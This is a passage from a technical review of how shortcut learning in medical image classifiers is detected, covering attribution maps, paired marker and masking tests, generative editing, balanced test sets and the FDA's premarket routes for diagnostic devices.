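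This is a good reason not to rely on external performance alone, but a clean map would not necessarily rule out the confounders that external tests miss. A laterality marker is easy to recognise on a map, but a patient's sex affects the whole chest and has no outline to look for. The confounders that an external test is most likely to miss may therefore be hard to see on a map too. The researchers also had advantages that an inspector may lack. They knew the images came from different sources, had already seen performance fall, and could compare the markers in the two collections.

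### Pneumonia, hip fractures and skin cancer

In other well-known cases, most of the evidence that a classifier relied on a confounder came from sources other than attribution maps. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, the maps highlighted the metal token, but the evidence that the classifier used differences between hospitals came from changing the disease rates.

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley and colleagues (2019) showed that their network relied on confounders by changing which patients were in the test set. The network detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78, and networks could also identify the scanner model from the image almost perfectly. When the researchers balanced the test set so that patient characteristics no longer predicted a fracture, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also balanced it for details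 of hospital care, including the scanner, the AUC fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. This is strong evidence against claim (c), that performance holds when the confounder's link to the disease is broken. But the test broke the links between many confounders and fracture at once, so it doesn't show how much of the loss was due to the scanner.

In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) measured how much skin cancer classifiers relied on the coloured patches in the ISIC collection. In their data, 46% of the benign images had a patch and none of the cancers did. They replaced the patches with artificial skin using an inpainting network, which fills a hole in an image with plausible content. They also pasted patches into 361 images of cancers.

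Adding a patch lowered the classifier's sensitivity from 0.886 to 0.191, so it missed about four in five cancers instead of one in nine. Removing the patches from benign images lowered specificity from 0.999 to 0.788, so the network still classified most of these lesions correctly without the patch. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may tend to appear beside lesions that are clearly benign. To check whether the pasted patches had simply hidden something important, they filled the same areas with artificial skin. This had little effect, so the patches themselves had changed the diagnosis.

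A second network, trained on images in which the researchers had replaced the patches with artificial skin, still dropped from 0.839 to 0.512 when they pasted patches into images of cancers. It had seen no patches in training, so it could not have learned that they indicate a benign lesion. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patches were too unfamiliar for it to handle reliably. Such a network would fail claim (b), that the output stays the same when only the confounder changes, even though it had not learned the shortcut.

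One of their control tests also revealed a possible confounder without using an attribution map. To check the inpainting, they replaced random areas near the edges of images that had no patches. In a few cases the replaced area contained ruler markings, and the predicted probability of cancer fell. The network may have used rulers as a sign of cancer, as the networks of Rieger and colleagues did. Nauta and colleagues also cite evidence that surgical markings on the skin can impair skin cancer classifiers. These markings are also visible, so an investigator could test their effect directly.

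### Suspicious maps without a direct test

Maps can also raise suspicions that researchers do not test directly. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published designs on 20,515 radiographs from 25 British hospital centres. Because every source included both infected and uninfected patients, these data should avoid the worst-case confounding of the earlier networks. The best design, XCEPTION NET, had an AUC of 0.78 on radiographs from hospitals in Leeds that contributed no training data.

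Harkness and colleagues examined maps for COVID-19 cases that this network had classified correctly. Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. More detailed gradient maps also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and printed annotations, which they describe as possible shortcuts. They did not report erasing any of these objects and rerunning the network. As the watermark experiment showed, a conspicuous object can attract attribution in a network that never learned to use it as a shortcut, so these maps on their own are weak evidence that the network relied on the objects.

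Their evidence about X-ray direction is somewhat stronger. Radiographers take a front-to-back image when a patient is too ill to stand in the usual position. In the training data, 83% of the COVID-19 cases and 65% of the others had front-to-back images. The maps highlighted the borders of the heart, whose appearance depends on the direction, and the network produced more false positives on front-to-back images.

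With these proportions, a classifier that used only the direction would have an AUC of about 0.59. The direction could therefore have helped the network, but it can't account for most of the network's performance. The false positives may also have come from other lung diseases, which patients who can't stand are more likely to have and which the networks often misclassified as COVID-19. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed images of equally ill patients taken in both directions.

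Harkness and colleagues also trained networks on radiographs cropped to a rectangle around the lungs. This did not improve performance, and in Leeds the AUC of XCEPTION NET was 0.77 with cropping and 0.78 without. They suggest that cropping removed annotations that the original network used as shortcuts. But a difference of 0.01 is no larger than the usual variation between their training runs, so it is weak evidence about what the original network used. Many devices remained in the cropped images, and the maps still highlighted them. The cropped network made even more false positives on front-to-back images than the original.

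### Classifying images without the relevant anatomy

Researchers sometimes have good evidence that a network uses irrelevant information but can't tell from its attribution maps what that information is. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) removed the lungs from chest radiographs and tested whether networks could still detect disease. They used 93,203 PadChest images and five conditions, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and pleural effusion. In the most severe version, they blacked out a rectangle around the lungs, which also removed the heart and much of the rest of the chest.

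Networks trained and tested on images with the lungs masked out had an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia and 0.85 for effusion. A simple model that used only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-rays had AUCs of 0.60 and 0.72. The area outside the mask therefore contained information about the diagnosis beyond these three facts. Some of this information could be real signs of disease, since fluid from an effusion may extend outside the mask. But a radiology resident who looked for the diseases in a sample of the masked images found only 2 of 35 cases, and one of these was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible.

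A network that can use the margins may not do so when the lungs are available, so Sourget and colleagues also tested networks trained on complete radiographs. For all five conditions, these networks did better on images without lungs than on images that showed only the lungs. With only the lungs visible, performance was close to or below chance for effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis (collapsed areas of lung). The networks were not trained on images of lungs against a black background, which may explain part of this failure. Unfamiliar images are a less convincing explanation for the high scores without lungs, because they would normally lower scores.

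The researchers then used SHAP to look for the cause, because earlier work had found that it performed better than Grad-CAM and similar methods on medical images with shortcuts. Some maps were easy to interpret. One map for an enlarged heart highlighted both the heart and a pacemaker, which makes sense because pacemakers and enlarged hearts often occur together. When the lungs were missing, however, the maps highlighted places at the edge of the image, far from the heart, and the researchers could see no reason why.

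An inspector could treat attribution at the edge of an image as a warning even without understanding it, but would not know what to remove from the training images or which hospitals were at risk. Sourget and colleagues add that SHAP explains one image at a time, so it may not reveal a shortcut that affects every image, such as a scanner's noise. On radiographs from the NIH, the networks trained without the lung rectangle had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.58, so most of the clues they had learned were evidently specific to PadChest.

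The same researchers found a less obvious confounder in photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by comparing the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the size of the cup inside it. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Networks trained on images without the disc performed close to chance, and SHAP highlighted the disc when it was present. Both results suggest that the network used the right part of the image, although SHAP also highlighted the edges of the eye, which differed between cameras.

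Sourget and colleagues then tested a network trained on images that showed only the disc, after slightly enlarging the visible area in the glaucoma images. Its AUC rose to 1.0, so its output depended strongly on the size of the visible area. This doesn't prove that the network trained on complete photographs used disc size, because a complete photograph has no cut-out edge. But it shows how a network could attend to the correct structure and measure the wrong thing about it. A mask of forbidden regions wouldn't include the optic disc, and a map that highlights the disc doesn't show whether the network used its size or the cup-to-disc ratio that doctors use. Disc size also varies between populations, so such a shortcut could harm patients from populations that are rare in the training data.

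### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Researchers have also tested the plausibility of attribution maps on a larger scale by comparing them with outlines that radiologists drew around the disease. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods on two collections of chest radiographs, one for pneumothorax and one for pneumonia. The methods included input gradients, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients but scores whole regions of the image.

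They scored each map by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the radiologist's outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights. A perfect map scores 1, and a random map scores roughly the share of the image that the disease covers. For comparison, they averaged earlier patients' outlines into a single map that they used for every new patient, and they trained networks specifically to locate the disease.

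| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, the best attribution method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only attribution method that did significantly better than the average outline, which doesn't use the patient's image. For pneumonia, the other seven did worse. An inspector who sees attribution where pneumonia usually occurs therefore learns little about the particular patient.

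Seven attribution methods have also been compared with radiologists at locating ten findings on the public CheXpert collection. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines on 668 test radiographs, and three others drew their own to measure human performance. All seven methods located the findings less well than these three radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its average overlap with the reference was 24% lower than theirs, and its brightest point fell inside the reference outline 29% less often than the point they chose.

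Small findings and complex shapes were the hardest to locate. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions, although it was higher than theirs for atelectasis and consolidation. A likely reason is Grad-CAM's coarse grid. When a 14 by 14 grid is stretched over a radiograph 2,000 pixels wide, each cell covers about 143 by 143 pixels. A hospital token or a thin drain may be much narrower than a cell, so the map can't show its shape.

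A later comparison suggests that Grad-CAM also performs poorly on three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images with DINOv2*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 correctly highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. The paper promotes a competing method, and its comparison does not separate the quality of the maps from differences between the networks, because each method explained a different network.

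### Maps from randomised and retrained networks

Arun and colleagues also tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's trained parameters with random values layer by layer, from the last to the first. A method passed if the similarity between its original and final maps fell below the average similarity between maps of two different images chosen at random. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia.

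They then compared maps from two separately trained networks of the same design, and maps from two networks of different designs. Here a method passed if the structural similarity between the maps was above 0.5. The table shows the diseases for which each method passed.

| Method | Better than average outline | Changes with random parameters | Similar after retraining | Similar across designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
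| Input gradient | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated Gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |
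| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |

XRAI located disease best, and its maps were also the most similar after retraining (0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia). But it failed the randomisation test on both, which may partly explain its consistency. If a map mostly follows the regions visible in the radiograph, two networks will produce similar maps even when they use different evidence. An inspector who chose XRAI for its plausible and stable maps might therefore learn little about the network.

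Attribution maps can look plausible even when the network has not learned anything about pneumonia. SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients both located pneumonia better when applied to a network with random parameters than when applied to the trained one. Any agreement between the random network's maps and the radiologists' outlines must come from the image and the attribution method.

Some of the thresholds are debatable. A method could fail the randomisation test even if its map had changed considerably, because two maps of the same radiograph share edges that maps of different patients do not. The cut-off of 0.5 for retraining is just the middle of the scale, and Cardozo and colleagues found that this index can give high values even for noise. Low similarity after retraining isn't necessarily an error, because two equally accurate networks may use different evidence, as with the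 electrocardiogram classifiers.

Randomisation is the more useful of these tests for certification because it can rule out a method whose maps barely depend on the network. Passing the test shows only that the maps depend on the network in some way. Guided backpropagation passed for both diseases when all the parameters were randomised, but in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments its maps strongly highlighted a hospital tag whether or not the network relied on it. Arun and colleagues mention that eye specialists in another study rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation, so an inspector with clinical experience may still miss this problem.

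### Whether the map or the model is at fault

When an attribution map doesn't match the radiologist's outline, the network may be using the wrong evidence or the map may be inaccurate. Suppose a classifier relies on chest tubes to detect pneumothorax. A faithful map will highlight the tube, much of which lies outside the outline of the collapsed lung, as Arun and colleagues point out, so the map will get a low score. Now suppose another classifier correctly uses the collapsed lung, but the attribution method highlights the ribs. This map will also get a low score, and an inspector who relied on that score would wrongly reject the classifier.

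A high score is also ambiguous, because an attribution method that tends to highlight the area where pneumothorax usually occurs can give a plausible map even for the classifier that uses the tube.

Comparing the maps with the output of a network trained to locate the disease doesn't show whether a mismatch comes from the attribution method or the classifier. Such a network learns from radiologists' outlines, so its success shows that the image contains enough information to find the disease. The classifier learns only from the diagnosis and may use other information in the image. Its maps could therefore differ from the outlines even if the attribution method were perfect.

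Support devices in the CheXpert images, such as chest tubes and pacemakers, help separate errors in the map from errors in the network, at least roughly. The networks detected whether a radiograph showed a device with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on a device in only 35.5% of cases. Radiologists asked to mark a device were right more than 90% of the time. A network could get some help from other clues, such as the posture of a very ill patient, but it seems unlikely to do so well without using the devices themselves, so most of the failure is probably due to the map.

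Chest tubes and pacemakers are also common confounders for other diagnoses. If Grad-CAM often fails to highlight a device when the network's task is to detect it, an inspector can't expect it to do so reliably when the device is a shortcut for pneumothorax. But an inspector would look at whole maps from many patients, not just the brightest point of one map, so the 35.5% is not the sensitivity of such an inspection.

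### Why the cases give no miss rate

The confirmed cases show that maps can lead investigators to a real confounder, but not how often they fail to. Researchers have a reason to publish when a map reveals a shortcut. If a network relies on a confounder but its maps look clean, the developers may never discover the problem and so have nothing to report. For example, 20 published shortcuts found through maps could come from 25 networks with shortcuts, a miss rate of 20%, or from 200, a miss rate of 90%.

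Examining more networks doesn't help if they all have the same kind of confounder. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*, DeGrave and colleagues created and audited hundreds of models to allow for variation between training runs. But these were variants of one representative design. Even a count of how many had suspicious maps would apply only to similar networks trained on image collections that differed in obvious ways. It would not show how often maps miss a subtle confounder in images from a single hospital.

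False alarms are equally hard to count. Harkness and colleagues' maps highlighted wires and annotations, but without a test of whether the network relied on those objects, nobody can tell whether the maps were right or were false alarms. A review that counted every suspicious map as a discovered shortcut would overstate the accuracy of inspection. To estimate the rates of false alarms and missed shortcuts, researchers need networks whose reliance on confounders they have established without using the maps, as in the experiments with planted confounders.

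Researchers in the published cases also tend to start with more information than an inspector would have. DeGrave and colleagues looked for a confounder after the network had failed on Spanish radiographs, and Sourget and colleagues used SHAP after finding that networks could classify images without lungs. Both groups had a reason to distrust a plausible map and keep looking. An inspector who sees only the finished device and a set of its maps lacks that warning and could stop at the first map that highlights the lungs.

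## Tests that change the confounder and measure the prediction

An inspector who can run a classifier, as well as see its attribution maps, can measure its reliance on a confounder directly by changing the confounder and comparing the outputs. Most of these tests need only images and the finished device, so the manufacturer doesn't have to disclose the network. But each test can change only certain confounders.

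### The paired marker test

A paired marker test for a hospital token starts with radiographs that have no token. The auditor pastes the token into a copy of each one, runs the classifier on both versions and records the difference in output. The auditor then does the reverse with radiographs that already have a token, removing it and filling the gap with plausible background. The test needs both directions because a classifier may respond much more strongly to adding a token than to removing one, or vice versa. In the skin cancer network that Nauta and colleagues tested, adding a coloured patch caused most cancers to be classified as benign, but removing one left most benign diagnoses unchanged.

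Editing may make an image unlike those the classifier was trained on, for example because pasting leaves a sharp edge. The auditor therefore needs a control copy with a neutral change in the same place. DeGrave and colleagues used a similar control when they swapped random patches of the same size. If the token raises the log-odds of disease by 0.8 and the neutral patch raises them by 0.7, the token itself explains little of the increase.

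*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested a melanoma network already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers compared three sets of 130 images to measure the effect of the violet ink that surgeons use to draw on skin. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), the ink raised the melanoma scores and significantly lowered specificity, so the device classified more harmless moles as cancer.

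An auditor can avoid digitally editing a skin photograph by drawing on the skin and taking a second picture, but repeating a radiograph would give the patient a second dose of radiation.

A result for one marker doesn't apply to other markers, or even to other versions of the same marker. In a later study, *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues digitally added scale bars from several manufacturers to images of the same 130 lesions. If a hospital token comes in a dozen local styles, the auditor would have to test each one.

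### How many pairs a pass requires

Suppose an auditor tests 300 independent pairs and the diagnosis doesn't change in any of them. If the token changed the diagnosis in a share $p$ of such patients, the chance of seeing no changes would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 5% when $p$ is 0.0099. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the token changes fewer than about 1% of diagnoses in such patients. The table shows how many pairs the auditor needs for bounds of about 1% and 0.1%.

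| Changed diagnoses in the test | Pairs for a bound of 1% | Pairs for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

The tighter bound requires ten times as much checking. If a radiologist spends two minutes on each edit, 299 pairs take about 10 hours and 2,995 take about 100. A device has to be much better than the bound to pass reliably. If a token changed only 1 diagnosis in 2,000, the device would have a 78% chance of showing at least one change in 2,995 pairs.

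The bound averages over all the patients tested, so it can be much looser for the patients who matter most. If 10% of the 300 patients have pneumonia, only 30 pairs test whether the token can hide the disease. Even if the prediction changed in none of those 30 pairs, the token could still hide up to 9.5% of pneumonias. In the scale-bar study, 23 of the 130 lesions were melanomas, so even if none of their predictions had changed, the bound for melanomas would have been about 12%.

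The pairs also have to be independent. Three radiographs from each of 100 patients don't count as 300 independent pairs, because if the diagnosis changes on one of a patient's images, it will probably change on the others too. In the worst case, the bound is 3% instead of 1%. Even with 300 different patients, the bound applies only to that token, in the positions tested, and to patients like those in the sample.

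### Score shifts and changed diagnoses

Comparing the classifier's scores reveals more than counting changed diagnoses. Suppose the classifier reports disease when the log-odds are above 0, and patients' log-odds follow a bell curve with an average of −3 and a standard deviation of 1. A token raises every patient's log-odds by 0.5. The diagnosis changes only for patients who start between −0.5 and 0, 0.5% of the total, so a test of 300 pairs has a 23% chance of finding no changes. In an emergency department with sicker patients, whose log-odds average −1, the same token would change 15% of diagnoses.

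An auditor who compared scores would detect this token's effect after a few dozen pairs. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across patients, the average shift over 30 pairs has a standard error of 0.09, so a shift of 0.5 is more than five standard errors from zero. An auditor who counted only changed diagnoses could pass the device on the first group of patients and not discover the problem until the device reached the emergency department.

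Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, so the auditor should report the largest shift as well. If none of 300 pairs shifts by more than 0.1 in either direction, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such patients would shift that much. This test needs the same number of pairs as the test of changed diagnoses but is more informative, because its result holds at any threshold a hospital sets for reporting disease.

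### Removing the anatomy

An auditor may suspect that a classifier uses the area around the relevant anatomy without being able to name a particular object there. The auditor can then cover the whole region the classifier should ignore, or cover the anatomy and see whether the classifier still works. If it performs well with the anatomy covered, it must be using something else. Sourget and colleagues ran this second test by removing the lungs from chest radiographs.

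Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations with Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, propose such checks as a quick, inexpensive step before trials at other hospitals. They tested the checks on a network that detects pancreatic cancer in computed tomography (CT) scans. The 82 normal scans came from a public collection made with Philips and Siemens scanners, and the 82 abnormal scans came from another made with General Electric scanners. The scanner's manufacturer therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

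The researchers made four versions of every scan: the complete scan, the pancreas alone, the scan with the pancreas removed, and an image of the scanner's noise. To make the noise images, they subtracted neighbouring slices from each other, which cancels most of the anatomy. They discarded patches that still contained edges, averaged the rest and enlarged the result. They then trained a separate network on each version.

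| Images used for training and testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Pancreas only | 0.82 |
| Complete scan | 0.95 |
| Pancreas removed | 0.97 |
| Noise only | 0.98 |

Without a confounder, the last two networks should have had AUCs of about 0.5. Each test set had only 17 patients, so the differences between the top three are not meaningful, but all three are far above chance. The networks trained on noise or without the pancreas did significantly worse on 116 patients from a separate collection, all scanned with the same scanner model.

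These AUCs show that the scans contain enough irrelevant information to identify the diagnosis, but not that the network trained on complete scans uses it. To measure how much that network relies on it, the auditor has to remove the pancreas from the test scans without retraining. A network that ignores the irrelevant information should then do no better than guessing. Mahmood and colleagues also include this test.

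Mahmood and colleagues removed the whole pancreas instead of just the tumour because tumours often distort the surrounding anatomy, but the outline of an enlarged pancreas could still be visible and may show that it contained a tumour. The noise images avoid this problem. A network may also do badly on covered scans only because they look unfamiliar, as with Sourget and colleagues' radiographs.

### Editing radiographs with generative models

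A generative model can fill a region with realistic content or add a disease to a normal radiograph. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe a free tool that edits a chest radiograph from a short text prompt, such as a request to add a lung mass. They used it to test whether classifiers treat one disease as evidence for another. For example, a classifier trained to detect hernias might have learned only to detect whether a patient seems ill.

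Cooke and colleagues first had a radiologist and a radiology resident check 800 edited images between them, and the two judged about 93% realistic. For six diseases, the tool added the requested finding in 89% to 99% of cases. It was less successful with emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%), so the researchers left these out of the tests.

They then added each disease to normal radiographs and ran four existing classifiers on the images before and after. All four changed their scores for diseases other than the one requested. In Ark+, which relied least on such shortcuts, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

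Some of these rises may have been correct, because a higher score for an enlarged heart is not an error if the heart looks larger. When the tool added fluid in the lungs, the readers also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images. For most other diseases the tool added, they saw one in 35% to 50% of the images. An auditor could avoid this problem by counting only the images in which readers see no second disease.

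Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may also make changes that no reader can see. They found differences in pixel brightness only where the requested disease should appear, which is somewhat reassuring, but a network can respond to very subtle patterns. One control would be to pass a normal radiograph through the tool and prompt it for a normal radiograph. Any change in the score would then come from the editing process.

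The researchers also trained a classifier on the edited images, which made it less reliant on other diseases. But each edit had added exactly one disease, and the classifier apparently learned this pattern from the edits, because it came to underestimate any disease when another was present. An auditor should therefore test with a different editing tool from the one used in training, for much the same reason that a held-out attribution method is useful.

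Generative editing can also fail to make the requested change. In *MaskMedPaint*, Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024) used a generative model to redraw the area around skin lesions so that rulers would no longer indicate melanoma. The model added a ruler to only 39.3% of the benign images and removed the ruler from only 46.9% of the malignant ones. The images were meant for training, where partial success still helps, but it would make an audit misleading. If adding a ruler changed every diagnosis, an auditor who assumed that all the edits had worked would conclude that it changed only 39% of them.

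### Balanced and reversed test sets

Auditors can also choose which patients to test without altering the images. In a balanced test set, the confounder is equally common in patients with and without the disease. A reversed-correlation test, which Viviano and colleagues used to compare training methods, reverses the confounder's link to the diagnosis. Auditors can use either method on a finished device.

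Müller and Berens show how much the choice of test set matters. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion on chest radiographs, with the patient's sex as the confounder, and drusen (deposits under the retina) on eye scans, with a simulated scanner effect as the confounder. They simulated this effect by filtering out a narrow band of fine detail across the whole image. The confounder matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. The table compares ordinary training with training that showed the networks the rare combinations of confounder and diagnosis more often.

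| Diagnosis and training | AUC, standard test set | AUC, balanced | AUC, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, ordinary | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Effusion, rare combinations repeated | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Drusen, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Drusen, rare combinations repeated | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The ordinary effusion network's AUC was 0.79 on both the standard and balanced sets, so an auditor who compared only those two would have missed the reliance on sex that the reversed set revealed. The second network's AUC of 0.88 shows that the shortcut had lowered the first network's performance on the balanced set too, but an auditor without the second network would have had no reason to expect more than 0.79.

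Testing on the standard eye scans also failed to reveal that the ordinary network had learned to use the filter. None of those scans had the filter, so the network scored 0.99 on them.

A balanced set can reveal more if the auditor reports accuracy separately for patients who fit the training pattern and patients who break it. Suppose a classifier is right for 95% of the first group and 63% of the second. Its accuracy on a balanced set is 79%, which might seem acceptable for a hard diagnosis, but the separate figures show the problem. The auditor can also use them to predict an accuracy of 65% on a set in which 95% of patients break the pattern. This calculation doesn't work for the AUC, because the AUC also compares patients across the two groups.

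The main difficulty is finding enough patients who break the pattern. If they make up 5% of 2,000 patients, there are 100 of them, so a test set in which 95% of patients break the pattern can contain at most 105 patients. These patients may also be unusual in other ways. For example, someone with a chest tube but no collapsed lung has probably just had treatment. A fall in performance could then partly reflect harder cases.

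### Other hospitals and other scanners

Testing at another hospital can change many confounders at once, including ones that nobody has identified. Jin and colleagues trained a network on chest radiographs from a Boston hospital, where its AUC was 0.714. On NIH radiographs the AUC was 0.490, no better than guessing.

An external test can't show which difference between the datasets caused the fall in performance. In the separate CT collection that Mahmood and colleagues used, scanning began about 40 seconds after the injection of contrast dye, compared with 70 to 85 seconds in the training scans. The timing affects how organs look, so even a network that used only the pancreas might have done worse.

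An external test can also miss a shortcut if the new hospital shares the confounder, as DeGrave and colleagues warned. The auditor can reduce this risk by choosing a hospital known to lack the suspected link between the confounder and the diagnosis, such as one that uses the same scanner for every patient, but this again requires the auditor to know which confounder to suspect.

The direct test for a scanner effect is to image the same patient on two machines, since a scanner can't be pasted onto an image as a token can. The second scan exposes the patient to more radiation. The patient may also breathe or lie differently, so the auditor needs repeat scans on the same machine for comparison. If the classifier's log-odds differ by 0.3 on average between two scans on one machine and by 0.35 between machines, the scanner itself has little effect.

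Scanning a phantom, an object of known shape and density that hospitals use to check their equipment, exposes no patient to radiation, so an auditor can scan it hundreds of times on each machine. The scans show how the machines differ in blur, noise and brightness. The auditor can then apply those differences to patients' images and run a paired test. The test uses patients' images because a classifier's output for a block of plastic is weak evidence of its output for patients.

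Such a simulation covers only the effects that the auditor has measured. Müller and Berens used a filter with one simple effect, whereas a real change of scanner has several. Jin and colleagues also tried to give the Boston radiographs the style of the NIH ones, but training on the edited images raised the AUC on real NIH radiographs only from 0.490 to 0.546. Their edits probably reproduced only a small part of the difference between the two collections. Noise images like those of Mahmood and colleagues can at least show whether the diagnosis can be predicted from the scanner's noise, without scanning anyone again.

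### Attributes that an auditor can't edit

A patient's age is even harder to change than the scanner, because it affects the bones, heart and lungs as well as the chance of disease. Using age may also be medically reasonable. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues therefore vary how much age information a network retains and measure whether its performance gaps change too (*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, 2023).

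Brown and colleagues trained networks to predict both the diagnosis and the patient's age from the same internal features. Strengthening the training signal from the age task makes the features carry more information about age, while reversing it removes some. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, 125 in total. For each network, they measured how accurately a simple model could recover age from the features and how much the rates of detected disease and false alarms varied with age.

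If the networks with more age information consistently have larger gaps, age is acting as a shortcut. The table shows the rank correlation between the amount of information about the attribute and the size of the gap.

| Diagnosis and attribute | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, link strengthened | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion and age, link removed | −0.12 | 0.22 |
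| Enlarged heart and race | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne and age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The first three rows are a good check of the method because the researchers controlled the link between age and effusion. To strengthen it, they dropped some older patients without an effusion and some younger patients with one, until the average ages of the two groups differed by 11.2 years. The correlation rose as expected, and it was no longer significant when they removed the link.

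These networks also show that knowing a network has information about an attribute isn't enough to tell how much its performance varies with that attribute. Brown and colleagues compared networks whose features predicted age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age in networks trained without the link, but by 47% in those trained with the strengthened link.

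Several tools look for the attribute only in a network's internal features. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) collected 13 such detectors and found that three always reported a shortcut in artificial data that contained none.

The acne result is harder to interpret. Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, and the networks were much worse at recognising acne in older patients. Brown and colleagues found no significant correlation and concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. But the correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 they count as a shortcut for effusion, and with at most 125 networks in each group, the data can't distinguish the two.

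Shortcut testing evaluates a training method rather than a single finished device, so an auditor would need the manufacturer's training data, a record of the attribute for every patient, and enough computing power to train all those networks. Brown and colleagues add that the test detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure how strong it is.

### Using a map to decide what to change

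All of these tests except the external test require someone to name a suspected confounder first, and an attribution map can help identify one. DeGrave and colleagues noticed the laterality markers on maps and then swapped the markers between images. The wires and annotations on Harkness and colleagues' maps would be obvious candidates for the same test.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) used maps this way on a large collection of everyday photographs. For each class, they separated the evidence a network used into components. A person then looked at example images and Grad-CAM maps for the ten most promising components, which took about 45 seconds per class. This search found 322 suspicious features in 233 classes, including the bird feeder in pictures of hummingbirds.

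The researchers tested each suspected feature on real photographs that showed the feature without the object. Four networks classified pictures of bird feeders with no birds as hummingbirds. Using real photographs avoids the objection that edited images look unnatural. A medical version could use radiographs of patients who still have a chest tube after their collapsed lung has re-expanded, although these patients may differ from others in more than the tube.

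An attribution map can also help interpret a test that has already found a problem. Cooke and colleagues edited images to add one disease, and when the score for another disease rose, they compared the maps from before and after the edit. In one classifier, attribution moved to the added disease rather than to where the other disease would normally appear. This is consistent with the classifier using the added disease as a shortcut.

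False alarms on an attribution map do less harm when the auditor tests each highlighted object. Suppose the maps highlight ten objects and the classifier relies on only two. Testing each object on 30 image pairs takes 300 edits, and editing the other eight should have little effect on the prediction. The auditor needs a stricter significance threshold than the usual 5%, because ten tests at that level have about a 40% chance of at least one false positive if none of the objects matters.

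An auditor won't test for a confounder that the maps miss unless they find it another way. They can look for further candidates in scanner records and in differences between the hospitals that supplied the images, or ask the technicians who took them. At Mount Sinai, for instance, purchasing records would have shown that the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers.

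## What regulators ask for before a diagnostic model is sold

Regulators in the United States and the European Union ask manufacturers to show that a diagnostic model performs well on new patients. Neither jurisdiction requires attribution maps. Their rules treat heat maps and other explanations, where they are mentioned, as information for the device's user. A manufacturer could still submit attribution maps as evidence that its classifier ignores a hospital token, and the regulator would have to decide what those maps prove.

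### Three routes to the American market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only some health AI as medical devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Programs that read radiographs for signs of disease are among those regulated, and they usually reach the market by one of three routes.

- In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.
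- A De Novo request is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predecessor. If the FDA grants it, the agency sets special controls, which later devices of the same type must also meet.
- Premarket approval (PMA) is for the riskiest devices. The manufacturer has to show that the device is safe and effective on its own evidence, without relying on an earlier device.

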